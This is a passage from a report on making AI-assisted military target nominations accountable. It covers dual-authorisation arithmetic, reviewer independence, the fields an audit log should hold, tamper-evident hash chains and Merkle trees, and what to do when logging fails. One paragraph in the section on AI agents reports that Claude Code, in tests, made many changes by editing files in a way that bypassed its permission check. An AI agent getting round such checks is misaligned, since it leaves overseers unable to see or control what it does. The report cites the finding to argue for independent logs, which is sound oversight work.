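That result assumes unrelated misses, but an error that fooled the first reviewer is more likely to fool the second. If each reviewer misses a wrong nomination with probability *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is:

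*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss an error. The second adds the errors both miss because they share a weakness. At a correlation of 0, one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses too, and at 1 they miss exactly the same cases. With *m* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, so about 20 of every 100 errors pass both reviewers.

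| Correlation between misses | Errors that pass both reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 |

If the correlation *ρ* between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, the pair does no better than one reviewer who misses 19.5% of errors. A unit might reach that rate more cheaply by giving one person better imagery and more time. It could estimate *ρ* and the individual miss rate *m* for its own staff by having supervisors seed the queue with known errors.

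A second reviewer also rejects some sound nominations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 sound ones, a single reviewer blocks 45, while two independent reviewers, either of whom can block a strike, block about 88. Some of those rejected targets may go on to kill people, so a unit has to account for the harm that extra caution can cause.

Double review also takes staff time. Two ten-minute reviews of each of the 1,000 nominations take 333 hours, while two 20-second reviews take 11. Double-checks of children's medicines in Westbrook's hospital averaged 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and confirming a human target should probably take at least as long.

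The 11-hour schedule would still assign two reviewers to every strike, but both would probably miss far more than 30% of the errors. If each missed 80% and their misses were independent, 64 of the 100 errors would get through, more than twice the 30 that would get past a single reviewer who missed 30%.

### How a second person can make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security for three reasons. Each extra guard is another person who might help a thief from the inside. Guards may put in less effort because they expect others to do the work. Managers who believe the site is safer may take bigger risks.

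The first reason applies only weakly to dual authorisation, because a disloyal authoriser cannot launch a strike without the originator, whereas an extra guard can open a gate alone. A disloyal authoriser could still block strikes or leak the target list.

Reduced effort is a more serious problem. In the illustrative case, suppose each reviewer relies on the other and misses 55% of errors instead of 30%. Even if their misses are independent, both will miss about 30 of the 100 errors (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30), the same number that one reviewer would miss working alone. Adding the second reviewer then doubles the staff time without catching more errors. Skitka's pairs may have behaved this way, although the experiment could not separate reduced effort from shared blind spots.

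Overconfidence in a second reviewer could cancel the benefit of adding one, even if both reviewers work hard. If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong nominations, and their misses are independent, 9% get through. But if commanders trusted the second review enough to lower the software's nomination threshold, and wrong nominations rose from 100 to 333, about 30 would get through, as many as with one reviewer before. A unit that adds a second approval should therefore keep its threshold unchanged until it has measured the effect.

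Sagan's argument is about redundancy that people take for granted, so a second approval can still help. But most of the benefit depends on keeping the correlation between the two reviewers' errors low.

### Making reviewers more independent

Separate evidence probably matters most, because a shared AI summary can mislead two careful people at once. The authoriser should confirm at least one essential fact from a source the AI system did not use, such as a recent drone flight or a human report. If two newspaper articles repeat the same intercepted call, they count as one source. This advice rests mainly on the arithmetic and on older intelligence practice, because none of the experiments above varied the reviewers' sources.

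Westbrook's primed checks failed, which is a reason to show the authoriser the evidence before showing them the AI output and the originator's case. For the same reason, the originator should not brief the authoriser in person beforehand, and the screen should hide the first approval until the authoriser has recorded a finding.

Training helps if it is specific. In the experiment with pairs, students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training did not reduce omission errors, however. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen brought a significant improvement. A unit should therefore use training to supplement separate evidence, not replace it.

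The display can make checking easier. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. On average, they showed no bias towards the computer and chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that people often follow a wrong output because they never look at the other evidence, rather than because they dismiss it. The result supports opening the original sources automatically, and the screen should show which findings came from software. Real reviewers will seldom have such exact reliability figures, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

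It is hard to make people feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but telling some pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. A warning above the signature box is unlikely to do better. Written questions about the sources at least make it harder for the reviewer to assume that the originator has already done the work.

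Finally, reviewers need few enough cases to do all this. The research review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. At ten minutes per nomination, one person can review 48 in an eight-hour shift without a break. The campaign against Iran averaged about 350 targets a day. Reviewing each one twice would take 700 reviews, or at least 15 such shifts. A command that cannot staff those shifts should send fewer nominations forward instead of shortening the reviews.

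## What the log should record

Some wrong outputs will get past both reviewers, and investigators will depend on the traceability log to find out how. Most computer systems already keep a log, but the usual minimum covers little of what investigators need.

### What existing standards provide

That minimum is control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that also contains the dual authorisation control. Each record has to establish six things:

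1. what type of event occurred;
2. when it occurred;
3. where it occurred;
4. the source of the event;
5. its outcome;
6. the identity of the people or things involved.

If the major in the warehouse case had glanced at the summary and approved the strike, the log entry "Approval, 09:44, terminal 9, targeting program, successful, Major M04, nomination N1" would satisfy all six points of AU-3. The entry would be the same if the major had spent 20 minutes reading the sources. AU-3 comes from computer security, where investigators mainly need to know who did what to which file. NIST lets organisations add fields, and a companion control, AU-2, requires them to explain why the events they log are enough to investigate an incident. A targeting cell could test its explanation by giving an outsider the log of an exercise and asking them to reconstruct one decision. The EU AI Act and the bills in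 Congress add some useful fields, but none lists everything described below.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published a vocabulary for recording lineage. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as an image, a report or a sentence. An activity, such as running a detection model, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened.

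The W3C distinguishes between using something and deriving something else from it. For example, a language model may receive nine reports but draw on only two when it writes a sentence. The log can reliably record that the software supplied all nine. Which reports support the sentence is a judgement, so the log should also record whether the model or a person made that judgement.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that records technical events and human decisions in one sequence. Every event has the same core fields, including an identifier, a time, an actor, an event type and the model involved. An approval is also an event, with a named owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. An investigator can then see whether a model changed before or after someone approved its use. Organisations can add stricter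 rules for particular uses. A targeting version could require two valid approvals before any strike order.

The researchers built a small working version, which shows that such a log is feasible, but they have not tested whether it helps investigators. They caution that a sequence of events does not prove that one caused another. If a major approves a strike ten seconds after opening a summary, the log is evidence, but not proof, that the summary persuaded the major.

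For everyday model use, Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access. A hash can confirm that a copy of a summary is genuine, but nobody can recover the summary from it. A strike nomination therefore also needs the fuller record, with four groups of fields: identity, input, output and action.

### Identity

| Field | Question it answers | Without it |
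|---|---|---|
| Verified person | Who did this? | Nobody can establish who gave either approval |
| Role | Was this person the originator, the authoriser or an adviser? | One person may have filled both roles |
| Authority | What allowed this person to approve this strike, and was it in force? | An invalid approval looks like a valid one |
| Session and terminal | Did the two approvals come from separate log-ins? | One person may have used a colleague's open session |
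| Time | In what order did things happen? | Evidence may seem to have arrived before or after it did |

Both approvers need personal accounts. Where other staff share a group account, NIST suggests recording the individuals who use it. The log should also store each person's role and authority at the time. A link to the staff directory would show a person's current post, which may have changed by the time an inquiry starts.

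Another control, AU-10, requires evidence strong enough that people cannot later deny an approval, usually a digital signature. An optional addition requires a check, before information moves to another system, that the reviewer's identity is still attached to exactly the information they reviewed. A signature proves that someone used the major's credentials, but it doesn't quite prove that the major used them.

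Time stamps need to use a common reference, such as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the clocks that produce them need to agree closely. If a drone's clock runs three minutes fast, footage that an officer watched two minutes before giving approval will appear to have arrived one minute after the approval.

### Input

| Field | Question it answers | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What did the originator ask, and how many times? | A leading question goes unnoticed |
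| System instructions | What standing instructions shaped the answer? | Nobody can tell whether an instruction to be brief removed the dates |
| Search and retrieved documents | What did the software look for, and what did it find? | Nobody can tell whether the model ignored contrary evidence or never received it |
| Data dates | When did someone observe this, publish it and retrieve it? | Old reporting looks current |
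| Location data | Which place do the coordinates mean? | An error in position looks like an error in identification |
| Model and version | What produced this output, and what else did it produce? | Investigators cannot find other nominations with the same fault |
| Settings | How low was the detection threshold, and how much randomness did the model use? | A change in settings looks like a change in the evidence |

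The log should keep every prompt in the session, including those whose answers the analyst discarded. "List the evidence that this building stores weapons" can lead to a different answer than "What is this building used for?", and an analyst who asked five times may have kept only the most persuasive reply.

System instructions are the standing text that the software sends to the model with every question, usually without showing it to the user. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their importance with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs the model version, instructions and settings that were in force when the chatbot made the recommendation. In many organisations these details are scattered across several tools and email threads. A military unit could give each set of instructions a version number, store the full text once and put only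 the number in each log entry.

For each source, the log should record the dates of observation, publication and retrieval, because any one of them can mislead on its own. An agent might see rocket motors in August, an agency might publish the report in September, and a model might retrieve it 14 months later. Only the August date shows how old the observation is.

Papantoniou and Hilton require the coordinate system, resolution, time and uncertainty to stay with map data at every step. Their worked example includes a mismatch between coordinate systems. Such a mismatch can move a point by 100 metres or more, which could put the aimpoint on the building next door.

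### Output

| Field | Question it answers | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text or all detections | What did the system return? | Investigators see only the part that somebody kept |
| Confidence | What score, if any, came with the output? | A marginal detection looks like a strong one |
| Alternatives | What other labels or answers did the system produce? | A close second choice disappears |
| Warnings | Did the system flag old, missing or conflicting data? | Nobody can tell a missing warning from an ignored one |
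| Model-written reasons | What explanation could people have read? | Investigators miss something that may have persuaded the reviewers |
| Screen contents | Which of these things could each person see? | A reviewer may get the blame for ignoring a hidden warning |

Investigators cannot replace a missing output by running the prompt again. Language models often choose partly at random among likely words, so a second run may give a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then.

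The log should record what the screen showed at the moment of decision. This is easy to overlook because the software already stores the text and the warnings, but a warning may sit in a closed panel, or a narrow window may cut off a source's date. The simplest record is a screenshot. A unit short of storage could instead keep the layout version and the data needed to rebuild the screen.

Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, such as "the loading door is wide enough for missile crates". The log should include these reasons because the analyst may have believed them, but it should label them as output written by the model, not as the explanation for the answer. The model generates the reasons in the same way as the answer, and they may not describe how it reached that answer, which is also a problem for audits. Papantoniou and Hilton likewise require that people can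 reconstruct a finished task without relying on a model's hidden reasoning. An investigator who wants to know why the summary left out the dates can run the model several times with and without one input, such as the instruction to be brief.

### Action

| Field | Question it answers | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | What did people change before using the output? | An editor's mistake looks like the model's, or the reverse |
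| Evidence opened | Which original sources did each person look at? | A careful check looks the same as a click |
| Time spent | How long did each person have the evidence on screen? | Approvals within seconds go unnoticed |
| Decision and reasons | Did the person approve, reject or return it, and why? | Nobody can learn from good rejections or spot repeated attempts |
| Version approved | Which text, target, weapon and time did the approval cover? | An old approval may seem to cover a changed plan |
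| Order | What instruction did the crew receive? | A difference between the approval and the order goes unnoticed |
| Result | What happened? | Errors in the field never reach the people who made them |
| Corrections | Who found a mistake, when, and whom did they tell? | Other units may go on using the bad output |

Ojewale and colleagues use another invented case, a hospital whose software drafts doctors' notes, to show why recording edits is useful. When patients' follow-up appointments start to slip, the safety team wants to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged. A targeting cell could calculate the same figure for its summaries. A high figure would justify a closer look but would not prove carelessness, since a good summary needs few edits.

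The time a reviewer spends on a report is also weak evidence by itself, because the report can stay open while the reviewer is on the telephone. It is more useful alongside the reviewer's written finding. A detailed note after six minutes with three reports suggests a real check, while "target confirmed" after four seconds does not.

The result may arrive days after the strike, and reports of civilian deaths may take months. The assessment team should therefore use the same nomination number as everyone else, and later information should go into new entries, with the old ones left unchanged.

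### What AI agents add

An AI agent asked about a warehouse could search three databases, have a second agent translate an intercepted call and request a drone flight before it answers. A log of only the question and answer would omit these steps. For each use of a tool, the log needs to record the agent and its version, the exact request, the response or error, the permission used and the step that led to the request.

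*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) treats every such tool call as an authenticated action under the agent's own identity, and every handover between agents as a possible gap in accountability. It also warns that a series of individually permitted steps can produce a result that nobody approved. All the steps therefore need a shared task number so that an investigator can examine them together.

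The log should also show where the authority for each step came from. In W3C's model, an agent can act on behalf of another agent, and the agent it acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The translation agent might act for the search agent, which acts for the analyst. The chain identifies everyone involved, but how much responsibility each bears is for commanders and courts to decide. Each link should record what the delegating party allowed, any limits and when the permission ended.

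Tracking delegated authority need not cause much delay. Tallam describes a digital token that gains a link at each handover. Each link records the identity, the reduced authority and the origin. Checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds in its developer's tests.

Making sure that the log catches every action is harder. Tallam also cites a test of how the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, handled deliberately ambiguous situations. The agent made 36.8% of its changes by editing files, which bypassed the permission check. A log attached to that check would have missed those changes. The databases, the drone scheduler and the system that sends orders should therefore each record the requests they receive, so that investigators can compare these records with the agent's own.

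### The warehouse entry in full

The complete entry for the warehouse is a series of linked events. The names, numbers and times below are invented. All events took place on Monday 16 November 2026, and the times are in UTC.

| Time and event | Who or what | What the log holds | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:02 Detection | Detection model D, version 4.1 | Image taken at 06:31, with its coordinate system; threshold 0.60. Two boxes at the loading door, "military transport", scores 0.83 and 0.79; second choice "civilian lorry"; no warnings | Image I1 |
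| 07:40 Question | Analyst A17, originator; own account, session 201, terminal 3 | "What is this building used for?", the only prompt in the session. Search of all reports on the site, with no date limit, found nine. **Newest observation: 16 September 2025** | Reports R1 to R9 |
| 07:41 Summary S1 | Language model L, version 2.3, acting for A17 | System instructions version 12, including "answer in one sentence"; randomness 0.2. Output: "The warehouse stores rocket motors". No confidence, alternatives, warnings or reasons. The screen showed no source dates | R1 to R9 |
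| 08:15 Nomination N1, first approval | Analyst A17, session 201 | No edits to the summary. Opened the image for three minutes and none of the reports. Proposed a strike on 18 November, 02:00 to 04:00, with a named bomb and two aimpoints | I1, S1 |
| 09:30 Source check | Major M04, authoriser under delegation order 7; own account, session 207, terminal 9 | Opened the image without boxes for four minutes and R7 to R9 for nine. Search of the past three months found nothing. "Two lorries, queue at side door, no guards. Newest report 14 months old" | I1, R7 to R9 |
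| 09:52 Return | Major M04, session 207 | Read S1 and N1 after recording the finding. "What shows the building's present use?" | N1 version 1 |
| 13:20 Drone flight | Drone crew C2, at A17's request | Video shows a red crescent on the roof | Video V1 |
| 13:50 Rejection | Major M04, session 207 | "The video shows a medical facility." No order issued, no strike | N1 version 1, V1 |
| 14:05 No-strike proposal | Analyst A17, session 201 | Proposes the building for the no-strike list | V1 |
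| 14:20 Correction | Analyst A17, session 201 | Marks S1 as no longer valid: "Rocket motors reported until 16 September 2025; medical use seen on 16 November 2026". Notice sent to everyone who opened S1 | S1, R9, V1 |

In the careless version of the case, the first four events would be the same. The fifth might be "Opened S1 for eight seconds, opened no sources, approved", followed by an order and the destruction of a clinic. The log would show that both officers had relied on a sentence without checking its sources, and that neither had seen a date. It would also show a likely cause, the instruction to answer in one sentence. Investigators could then search for every other summary made under version 12 of the instructions.

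Software can follow these links if the log stores them in a standard form. In W3C's notation, part of the entry would look like this:

```
entity(R9, [ex:observed="2025-09-16"])
used(summarise, R9)
wasGeneratedBy(S1, summarise)
actedOnBehalfOf(modelL, analystA17, summarise)
wasInvalidatedBy(S1, correction)
```

The first line gives the newest report and its observation date. The next two record that the summarising step used that report and produced the summary. The fourth names the analyst the model acted for, and the last records that the correction invalidated the summary. The summary stays in the log, so investigators can still see what people read that morning.

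### Intelligence reports

The log for an intelligence report needs the same four groups of fields. Most of the report's readers will never see the log, so the report itself must include the facts they need to judge it. Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, specify many of these facts.

The first is ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It requires a numbered citation whenever a judgement depends on a source. The citation should point to the most original usable source and include the originator, the date and an identifier readers can use to find the source. If a source's information is much older than the source, the analyst must add a note. An analyst who cited the warehouse summary would need such a note, because the summary dates from November 2026 but its newest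 information is from September 2025.

ICD 206 also requires agencies to keep a copy of sources that might otherwise disappear, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year. An analyst's exchange with a chatbot fits this description well, although the directive is older than today's chatbots. In a crisis, an agency may publish a report without its sources and reissue it with them within 30 days. The directive covers only the types of product that agencies designate, so it may not cover an informal summary in a targeting cell.

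The second directive, ODNI's ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the reasoning. It requires analysts to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. The sentence "The warehouse stores rocket motors" combines all three. The information is that nine reports described motors there, the assumption is that nothing has changed since, and the judgement is that the motors are still there.

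ICD 203 also defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. It treats the analyst's confidence in the evidence separately and does not allow it in the same sentence as the likelihood. A model's score is different from both. The score of 0.83 for one of the lorries falls in the "very likely" range, but that phrase would be justified only if tests had shown that about 83% of objects with that score really are military transport. The log should therefore store the score under its own name and leave the probability to the analyst.

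On 2 December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a newer standard on citing public and commercial information, Federal News Network reported. According to MeriTalk, it outlines how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, including classification models and generative AI. Its full title in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* refers to publicly available information, commercially available information and open source intelligence, so the standard may not cover a model's summary of secret reports. The general rules of ICD 206 would still apply if the summary went into a designated product.

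### How an AI summary loses its label

A label on the first report is not enough, because other reports will quote it. Suppose nobody catches the warehouse error:

1. On 17 November, Report A states that the warehouse stores rocket motors. A footnote reads "AI summary of nine reports, newest from 16 September 2025".
2. On 24 November, Report B repeats the sentence and cites Report A.
3. On 1 December, a database team enters "rocket motor storage" and cites Report B.
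4. In January, another analyst asks a language model about the building. It finds the nine old reports, Report A, Report B and the database entry, and answers that 12 sources support the claim, the newest from December.

Every citation in this chain is accurate, but by the third step the AI label and the old date have disappeared, and by the fourth a single claim seems to have three recent confirmations. Analysts call this circular reporting. It is much older than AI, but a language model can repeat a claim in far more documents than a person could.

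Lineage identifiers prevent the loss if they stay attached to the sentence. The summary gets its identifier, S1, when the model produces it. Anyone who copies the sentence also copies S1 and the identifiers of the nine reports behind it. The database can then display "AI summary, newest observation 16 September 2025" beside its entry. When the second model finds 12 documents, the software can trace them back to nine original reports. If a drone later photographs the clinic, the agency can search for S1 to find and correct Report A, Report B and the database entry.

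The rule about citing the most original source solves only part of the problem. If Report B cites the nine old reports directly, readers can see how old they are, but not that a model turned them into one sentence. The log should record both the original sources and the AI step between them and Report B.

ODNI already has a machine-readable format for source citations, meant to improve traceability and to show collectors how often analysts use their reporting. When an agency removes sensitive details from a report so that more people can read it, ODNI allows the citation to be reduced to a standard, unclassified identifier, so the source can still be traced. For links between organisations, Ojewale and colleagues propose a signed pointer to a log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An ally could confirm that the entry exists without reading it, but would need the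 owner's help to learn what it contains.

Identifiers are lost when people copy by hand. An officer may hear a sentence in a briefing and type it into a new report. The report-writing program could prompt for a source identifier for each factual sentence and search for similar wording in earlier reports, but the search would miss a thorough paraphrase.

### What to leave out

More logging is not always better. NIST warns that unnecessary details can mislead investigators, bury the information they need and put people's privacy at risk. Several things should stay out of the main log:

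- **Names of secret informants.** A code is enough, with the key in a separate system that few people can open.
- **Passwords and access tokens.** The log should identify the credential that someone used, but not its value.
- **Personal details of bystanders.** Footage of patients queuing at the clinic belongs in a restricted store, with a pointer in the log.
- **Constant monitoring of staff.** Keystrokes and webcam pictures would add little to the list of evidence opened. Ojewale and colleagues also warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers.

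The argument for keeping more is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The detection model drew no box around the queue at the side door, yet the queue was one of the first signs that the warehouse might have a new use. For strikes, detentions and published assessments, the log should preserve everything the originator and the authoriser could see, and access to it should be restricted to protect privacy.

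Outputs that nobody acts on can have much shorter entries. A detection model may mark thousands of objects a day, and most of them need only a time, a model version, a hash and a pointer to the image. The unit should still keep the full output until it is clear that nobody has used it, because an ignored detection can become evidence for a nomination weeks later.

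## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and available

In the careless version of the warehouse case, the fifth log entry records that the major opened the summary for eight seconds, opened no sources and approved the strike. After the bombing of the clinic, someone who controls the database might want to change "eight seconds" to "eight minutes", or to delete the entry. In an ordinary database, either change could leave no trace.

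A tamper-evident log is built so that investigators can detect changes to its records. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing AI agents, find that regulators in several jurisdictions are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs. This may overstate the agreement on tamper evidence, because the Chinese and EU rules they quote require records but do not mention detecting alterations.

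### Chaining the entries

The kind of hash that ties an approval to one version of a nomination can also serve as the fingerprint of a log entry. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a fingerprint of 32 bytes, whether the input is one word or an hour of video. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. Ojewale and colleagues built their working version this way:

1. The program combines the first entry with the fixed word "GENESIS" and computes a fingerprint.
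2. It combines the second entry with the first fingerprint and computes the second fingerprint.
3. It repeats this for every new entry.

The fingerprint of entry *n* is *hₙ* = *H*(*eₙ*, *hₙ*₋₁), where *H* is the hash function and *eₙ* is the entry itself. An auditor repeats the calculation from the start and compares the results with the stored values. If someone has changed "eight seconds" in entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches. If the forger corrects that fingerprint too, the mismatch moves to entry 6.

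A forger who controls the whole file can defeat this check by recomputing every later fingerprint, which takes very little time. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. For a plain chain, this is true only if the auditor can compare the result with a copy of the latest fingerprint from outside the system. They do suggest lodging fingerprints with an outside timestamping service.

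### Signatures and outside copies

Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite. NIST gives signed hashes as an example of protecting audit records. The logging program signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A forger therefore needs the secret key as well as the file, so the key should be kept in a separate device that the database administrators cannot open. Signatures do not reveal missing entries at the end of the log, because the remaining signatures are still valid.

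Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint outside the system deals with both problems. If the logging program sends one to the inspector general's office every minute, anyone who later rewrites or shortens the log will produce a file that does not match the office's copy. Entries made since the last copy can still be changed or removed without detection, so each strike approval should trigger a new copy immediately.

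A fingerprint can reveal a change but cannot restore the original entry, so someone also needs to hold full copies. NIST's AU-9, on protecting audit information, offers several options:

- **A physically separate system.** An intruder who breaks into the targeting program does not automatically reach the log.
- **A different operating system.** One software flaw is less likely to expose both machines.
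- **Write-once media, such as recordable discs.** A USB drive with a write-protection switch does not qualify, because someone can switch the protection off.

The second copy should also be kept outside the chain of command whose decisions it records. If one commander can order changes to both copies, the second adds little as evidence.

### Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million

In a simple hash chain, an auditor who wants to check one entry against the latest fingerprint needs every later entry as well, including many that the auditor may not be allowed to read. A Merkle tree avoids this. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. For the first seven events in the warehouse log, the tree looks like this:

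```
                 root
               /      \
          H1234        H567
          /   \        /   \
       H12    H34    H56    H7
       / \    / \    / \
     H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

H4 is the fingerprint of the analyst's nomination. To prove that the nomination is in the log, the auditor needs the nomination itself, three other fingerprints (H3, H12 and H567) and a trusted copy of the root:

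1. Compute H4 from the nomination.
2. Combine H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. Combine H12 and H34 to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 and H567, and compare the result with the trusted root.

If they match, the nomination was in the log when the program computed that root. The proof holds only if nobody can construct a different entry with the same fingerprint.

Each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* of them, rounded up. A million is just under 2²⁰, so a proof for a million entries takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log to two million entries adds one more fingerprint.

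The tree can also show that the log has only grown. An auditor who saved H1234, the root after four entries, needs only H567 to confirm that the seven-entry log begins with the same four entries. For a log of a million entries, this check needs at most 21 fingerprints.

The web already uses this method in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that verify websites' identities. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone with the receipt can later demand proof that the entry is in the log, and the operator's failure to supply it is evidence of a fault or dishonesty. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. In the careful version of the warehouse case, the major's terminal would keep a receipt for the rejection, so nobody could remove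 the rejection undetected and send the nomination to an officer more likely to approve it.

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work and treat each log as a trusted third party. Anyone can monitor a public certificate log, so people can more easily notice that they have seen different versions. A secret targeting log has few readers, so at least two independent offices should receive its roots and compare them regularly.

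### Finding what never reached the log

Chains, trees and signatures reveal changes to what someone recorded, but they do not show that an entry was true or that every event has an entry. For example, a recorded reading time can be misleading even if no one has altered it, and an order that a crew receives by telephone may not be logged at all.

Other records can help with the first problem. NIST suggests comparing audit records with physical access records, so door logs could show whether the major was in the building when the major's account was used to approve the strike.

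Detecting missing entries requires different checks. The simplest is for each program to number its entries, so that a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that one is missing. Numbering does not reveal the loss of the latest entries, so each program should also write a short entry every minute when nothing else is happening. More than a minute without an entry then indicates a fault.

Neither method catches an action that bypassed the program. To find one, auditors have to compare the log with records that other people keep for their own reasons, such as the counts ground crews make of bombs they have to replace. Each weapon release should match an order, and each order should match two approvals.

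Suppose crews release 352 weapons in a day and 349 of them match separate orders. Two of the other three are second bombs that crews dropped under a single order, which the order should have allowed for. The last has no order or approval and needs an investigation. Auditors should also look for approvals without a strike, which may be cancelled missions or strikes that nobody logged. For intelligence, they can match every published report against an approval to release it.

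The server that runs a language model should keep its own count of requests, which auditors can compare with the number of prompts in the log. This can reveal analysts' unrecorded questions to the model, which checking weapons use against approvals will not.

### What to do when the log fails

The strictest policy is to refuse to act when no record can be written. Certificate Transparency similarly aims for browsers and other programs to eventually reject certificates that are not in a log. A strike system could likewise hold an order until it has a receipt for each approval.

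NIST's AU-5 lets an organisation choose how its system responds to a logging failure. The system can shut down fully or partly, continue with limited functions, overwrite the oldest records, or stop recording. The last two are unacceptable for strikes because they destroy evidence or fail to record it.

Blocking strikes when the log fails keeps people from disabling it to carry out an unrecorded strike, but it also means an enemy could stop a force from fighting by cutting a cable or filling a disk. NIST accepts that a logging failure may not justify shutting down a system that supports an organisation's core mission. The right choice depends on whether the strike can wait until the log is repaired.

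A backup log makes this choice less frequent. NIST allows the backup to record less than the main log, as a short-term measure. For strikes, it should at least record the two approvals, the evidence behind them and the order. A workable policy would be:

1. If the main log fails, the system writes to a local backup and strikes continue.
2. If the backup fails too, AI-assisted strikes stop unless the narrow emergency exception applies. In an emergency, someone writes down the target, the time, the approver and the reason on paper, and staff enter the note into the log as soon as it works again.
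3. Cancellations always go through, with or without a log, because a software fault must not keep a mistaken strike alive.

Staff should get a warning well before the log's disk is full. Auditors should examine every switch to the backup log, especially if the main log often fails shortly before strikes.

### Clocks and units out of contact

NIST's AU-8 leaves each organisation to decide how precise its time stamps must be. Clocks that agree to within a second are enough to establish whether the major read a report before approving a strike, but logging an AI agent that takes five actions a second requires agreement to within tens of milliseconds. If two clocks can each be wrong by 100 milliseconds, their time stamps cannot show the order of events less than 200 milliseconds apart.

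Fingerprints sometimes show the order of records without a clock. An approval that contains the summary's fingerprint must have come after the summary. Nobody can invent an entry on Thursday and make it fit a root that the inspector general received on Monday.

A ship or patrol without a link has to keep its own log and merge it later. NIST describes this kind of local storage as temporary, until the system can reach the main store. The unit and its headquarters could proceed as follows:

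1. Before losing contact, the unit copies the latest headquarters root into its first entry. This shows that the local log began after that root existed.
2. While out of contact, the unit numbers, chains and signs its own entries.
3. After reconnecting, it sends the whole chain. Headquarters checks it and adds its final fingerprint to the main log, with the time of arrival.
4. Staff compare the clocks. If the unit's clock is four seconds slow, they log the difference and leave the original time stamps alone.

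Software can display the headquarters and unit logs on one timeline. Headquarters should not insert the unit's entries into its own chain in time order, because that would break the chain. NIST's AU-7 requires that such reports leave the original content and order of the records unchanged. Investigators need entries from both logs to see, for example, that headquarters withdrew an approval at 10:02 and that the unit, still out of contact, carried out the strike at 10:05.

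A unit that controls both the device and the signing key could rewrite everything logged since its last contact until it reconnects. A fingerprint is only 32 bytes, so a unit with a weak radio link could send one after each strike, unless it has to keep radio silence. If an explosion then destroyed the device, headquarters would know that a record had existed but not what it contained.

### How much storage the log needs

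Text takes up little space, but imagery takes up a lot. The following estimate is for a command that handles 1,000 nominations a day. The sizes are assumptions, and real ones could easily be several times larger or smaller.

| Material | Assumption for each nomination | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries, prompts and outputs | 50 entries of 10 kilobytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Source reports | 10 reports of 100 kilobytes | 1 gigabyte |
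| Screenshots | 10 of 1 megabyte | 10 gigabytes |
| Satellite imagery | One image of 1 gigabyte | 1 terabyte |
| Drone video | Two hours at 5 megabits per second | 4.5 terabytes |

The total is about 5.5 terabytes a day, or 2,000 terabytes a year. The entries and source reports take up only 1.5 gigabytes a day, so a year of them would fit on one ordinary drive. Cost therefore limits how much video can be kept, but it is a poor reason not to log prompts and approvals.

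For large files, the log needs only the fingerprint, size and location, while the file stays in the imagery archive. If 40 nominations rely on the same satellite image, the archive needs only one copy. This command would make 50,000 entries a day, and their fingerprints would take up 1.6 megabytes.

This arrangement works only if the archive keeps the original for as long as the log needs it. Compressing an image changes its fingerprint even if the picture looks the same, so staff who compress images should also keep the originals.

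Fingerprints can also reveal short or predictable contents. For example, a town five kilometres square contains 25 million one-metre squares. Someone with the fingerprint of a target's coordinates could compute the fingerprint of every square's coordinates and find the match, probably within a minute on an ordinary computer. Appending a long, secret random number to the coordinates before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

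### How long to keep it

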